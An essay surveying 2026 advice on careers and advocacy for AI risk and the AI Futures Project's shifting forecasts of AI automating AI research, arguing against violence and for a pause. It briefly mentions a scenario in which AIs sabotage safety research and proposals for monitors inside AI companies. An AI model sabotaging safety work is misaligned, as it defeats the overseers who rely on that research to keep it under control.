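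Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours focuses on politics. His *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) suggests seven actions for people who can't switch jobs, beginning with speaking candidly to friends and colleagues, being outspoken on social media, and contacting elected representatives by letter, phone and in person. The first two overlap with Lifland's suggestions, but Wiblin explains more clearly how they would help. He argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few people treat it as a top issue. Politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about, so they would act if voters cared more. In his view, the US government could then stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily, because the work depends on a few thousand experts and enormous buildings at known locations.

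For readers outside the US and China, Wiblin also suggests that a middle-sized country could declare AI companies' attempts to automate their own research a national emergency, and that others might follow. This at least partly answers the developer's question about what someone without money or power could do. Wiblin's guess that the public could have more influence than the AI companies is harder to assess. It seems plausible to me only if people ask for something specific, since a government under pressure to "do something about AI" can satisfy that demand with a law about deepfakes.

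People who would rather fund this work than do it can start with Vael Gates's *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026). Gates argues that public organising may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given how urgent it is and how much it could achieve. Both charities and the separate American nonprofits that can lobby freely are short of money. Gates thinks that this makes groups timid, and that they need more funding within weeks rather than months.

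Gates acknowledges that the groups wrote most of the summaries and that nobody has independently checked them. Gates is also sympathetic to the cause, having founded one such organisation, Humans in Control, in January 2026 and led it until August. The roundup is a better guide to which groups exist than to which ones work, so a donor should ask for results that an outsider can check, such as a legislator who changed position. Volunteering is open to more people than fellowships are. Humans in Control is looking for students, parents and people in small cities and rural areas who can give regular time, and few of them could move to Washington or Berkeley for a fellowship.

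Career advisers have moved in this direction too. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* now lists AI safety advocacy as a career path, alongside policy and technical research.

### Why not something more drastic?

Lifland gives no examples of the "extreme uncooperative actions" he rules out. Violence and sabotage clearly fail his common-sense test, and peaceful protest clearly passes. Leaks are less clear, but many people would admire the person in AI 2027 who tells the *New York Times* that the AIs are sabotaging safety research.

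The obvious objection is that fellowships and phone calls seem far too mild a response for anyone who believes AI may kill everyone within a few years. Appealing to common sense doesn't immediately settle the matter, because common-sense ethics allows people to use force in self-defence.

However, it allows force only against an imminent threat, when nothing gentler would work and force has a good chance of stopping the threat. On Lifland's own forecast, AGI was probably years away, and catastrophe was not certain even then. Lawful options remain, including the political pressure Wiblin argues for. An attack on one company would not stop its rivals in the US and China, and it would injure people who aren't trying to hurt anyone. It would also discredit everyone else asking for caution. Companies would probably become more secretive, just when outsiders need to see what they are doing.

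The ethical case goes beyond these practical reasons, because most people think it is wrong to kill or maim innocent people even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

People also have reason to distrust these calculations. Suppose 100 worried people each have a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that some drastic act would help. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63%, by the same formula as for the fellowship applications. One person is enough to carry out an attack, so even a group of mostly sensible people needs a rule that its members follow even when they think breaking it would help.

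## Does the advice still hold when the forecasts move?

In the year and a half after the post, the AI Futures Project first pushed its forecasts back, then moved them so much earlier that it now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. Lifland's general advice, to act soon without betting everything on a date, fits both changes. His list of things to work on holds up less well, because some of them take years to produce results and the group now thinks the decisive choices could come within months.

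### Later, then sooner

The group's dates are easy to misread because it has changed which milestone it reports. In mid-2025 it gave dates for AGI. Its 2026 forecasts start with the Automated Coder, the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes later, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this definition of AGI when it charts its forecasts over time.

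| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AGI | about 2028 | about 2032 |
| Turn of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasts moved later around the turn of 2026 by more than the table suggests, because an Automated Coder in late 2029 would mean AGI arrives even later. One reason for the change is that measurable progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%.

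By April the forecast dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo explained that AI's coding abilities had improved faster than the group expected. METR tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. He now thought this length was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. The group's medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

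The forecasts changed only slightly in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates from each. But Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070, a range so wide that its midpoint is a poor basis for planning a career.

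### One report from inside Anthropic

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

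The biggest reason was a report by METR, whose staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

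From these figures, the group estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. The rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. AI 2027 reaches that level about five months later. The group's own model had not predicted this, and even Kokotajlo's version gave a speedup this large by November less than a 4% chance.

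Neither of METR's figures is firm. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check that figure.

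The group used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive, given a 1.7-fold speedup. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", an AI's skill at choosing which research to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027, and employees' reports of their own speedup point to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027.

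The agreement is less impressive than it looks because so much of the evidence comes from one company. The February date deserves the least weight. When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, and keeping only the few runs that match what happened doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out where their model went wrong.

### How likely is 2027?

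Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, but later argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that AI probably explains less of the acceleration than METR believes. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but apparently not in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. If computing power for experiments had grown to twice its usual trend, a model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5, still a large acceleration.

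Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up researchers as much as the 1.7 requires. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the reasoning behind that requirement. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone would require them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms come from both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms. Cotra allows for a gain of two to three times, so labour must go four to nine times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff had reported a speedup of 12 times.

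That 12 came from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that with even a sevenfold speedup, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. This follows if a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, because a team would then need 49 times as many people to match the speedup. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, they estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli converts this into a speedup of about 1.3 times for researchers and only 10 to 12% for overall progress.

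The OpenAI figure understates AI's whole effect, because researchers using GPT-5.2 would still have AI help. Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be higher, but the figure is still far from 7 or 12. People are also likely to think harder about what they would give up than about how much faster they feel.

Another objection applies to TED-AI but barely to a SAR. An AI that beats every AI researcher might still need data from medicine, law or engineering to beat the experts there, and research inside an AI company may not supply it. METR studied only the automation of AI research. Tadepalli takes no firm position on how serious this bottleneck is, but the possibility is a good reason to treat the 35 to 65% more sceptically than the forecast for a SAR.

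Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the evidence but is more cautious than the group. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. His position fits the public evidence best. Progress at Anthropic has almost certainly sped up, but nobody outside the company can say with much confidence by how much or why.

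The post's case for urgency can hold despite this disagreement. The researcher Ege Erdil is the sceptic in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), and his median for full automation is 2040. He still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's 20% in about two years is close to the odds Lifland gave AGI by 2027 when he wrote the post, and Lifland thought those were high enough to justify urgency.

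### Acting now or training first

A higher chance of early AGI makes long training look worse, by an amount that depends on what the training adds. Suppose someone can either start useful work worth 1 now, or train until the start of 2028 and then do work worth m. The training has value only if AGI hasn't arrived by then. If p is the chance of AGI before 2028, training is worth m(1 − p) on average, so it is the better choice when m(1 − p) exceeds 1.

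With m = 3, training is worth 2.4 at p = 0.2, the top of Lifland's range in mid-2025. At p = 0.65, the top of the group's range in November 2026, it is worth 1.05 and is still narrowly the better choice. With m = 2, training is the better choice at p = 0.35, where it is worth 1.3, but the worse one at p = 0.65, where it is worth 0.7, so the group's own range is wide enough to reverse the answer.

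These values of m are invented, and the two probabilities are for different milestones. Lifland's was for AGI as he then defined it, and the group's is for TED-AI. The example also assumes that work matters equally whether AGI comes early or late. If work done before an early AGI counted double, because there was so little time to do it, acting now would be worth 1.65 at p = 0.65 and would easily beat training for three times the impact. If an early AGI would end badly whatever anyone did, acting now would be worth only 0.35, and training would be much better.

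The value of m also varies widely between people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in an interview recorded in May 2026 that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and that timing should depend on career stage. A senior government official can use their influence immediately, while a new graduate has little influence and can gain far more by building skills. Todd also thinks people can move into many policy, communications and operations jobs within a couple of months. Anyone who manages that hardly has to choose between acting now and building skills first, though the competition for fellowships suggests that many people won't manage it.

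AI could take the jobs Todd recommends, but he argues that partial automation often raises wages and employment first. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that reads scans makes them more productive without replacing them, and their numbers have grown. Cash machines halved the staff a bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years before smartphones reduced it. He recommends skills that are hard for AI, such as managing people and making messy judgements, and skills that make AI more useful, such as reviewing its code.

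This is reassuring for a future campaigner or civil servant, but less so for someone training to do technical alignment research. A SAR would end partial automation in AI research, and Todd accepts that jobs decline once automation is complete. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November Todd had extended Anthropic's figures and found that the company's research could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. A student who plans to spend two years learning to run experiments should probably look for a way to contribute sooner.

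### Work that pays off within a year

Nikola Jurkovic would go much further. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. If the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause within 6 to 12 months, or aggressive pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on things whose benefits will come too late.

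Jurkovic recommends persuading the AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or lobbying California for a law or executive order that requires them to. Jurkovic thinks lobbying Congress or the administration becomes promising only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months. Technical people outside the companies should measure AI progress, the automation of research and the use of computing power, because a pause would depend on these measurements. They should also investigate incidents and signs of misalignment, with help from company staff. Some people should keep working on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

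It is difficult to get something done in California within a year. Bills there usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Anything faster needs a budget measure, an executive order, emergency powers or an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. However, Jurkovic counts only about 15 people working full-time on AI safety legislation in the state, so one more capable person could make a real difference. By 20 November, California had also unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) covers these proposals and argues that it is premature to give up on policy.

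Jurkovic's changing forecasts are a reason not to reorganise your life around the latest one. An earlier guide by Jurkovic, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, assumed a median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the median to the end of 2029, having expected too much AI progress in 2025. A November edit to the guide returned it to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report. Revising a forecast like this is good practice, but someone who changed jobs with each revision would have had little time to finish anything.

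Mowshowitz offers a better test. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. He is mainly discussing what society should do, but the test also applies to careers. A law student could pass it by staying enrolled and contacting legislators every week. Someone with enough savings could spend six months lobbying for independent monitors in AI companies, which would be useful in 2027 or 2035. Dropping out with no money and no fallback fails the test, as does a four-year degree with no contribution before graduation.

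### From a list of options to a pause

The AI Futures Project has moved closer to Jurkovic's position. In June 2025 Lifland suggested a wide range of careers and mentioned organised advocacy in only one sentence. By July 2026 the group was recommending an international deal to delay superintelligence. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially pace frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to align a SAR and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

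The message was even more direct by 1 December. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious about a deal. If China refuses and seems determined to race, he would have the US resume only as fast as it must to keep its lead.

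Amodei had proposed a smaller step, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would delay a SAR by about 2 months and TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. Amodei also committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay a SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland welcomes both but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China.

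That last belief is about how hard alignment is, so another change in the forecasts wouldn't undermine it. If the forecast for a SAR slipped to 2030, the group would have less reason to demand a pause this winter, but it would still want the international deal. Readers can help bring about either the pause or the deal by putting pressure on companies and politicians.
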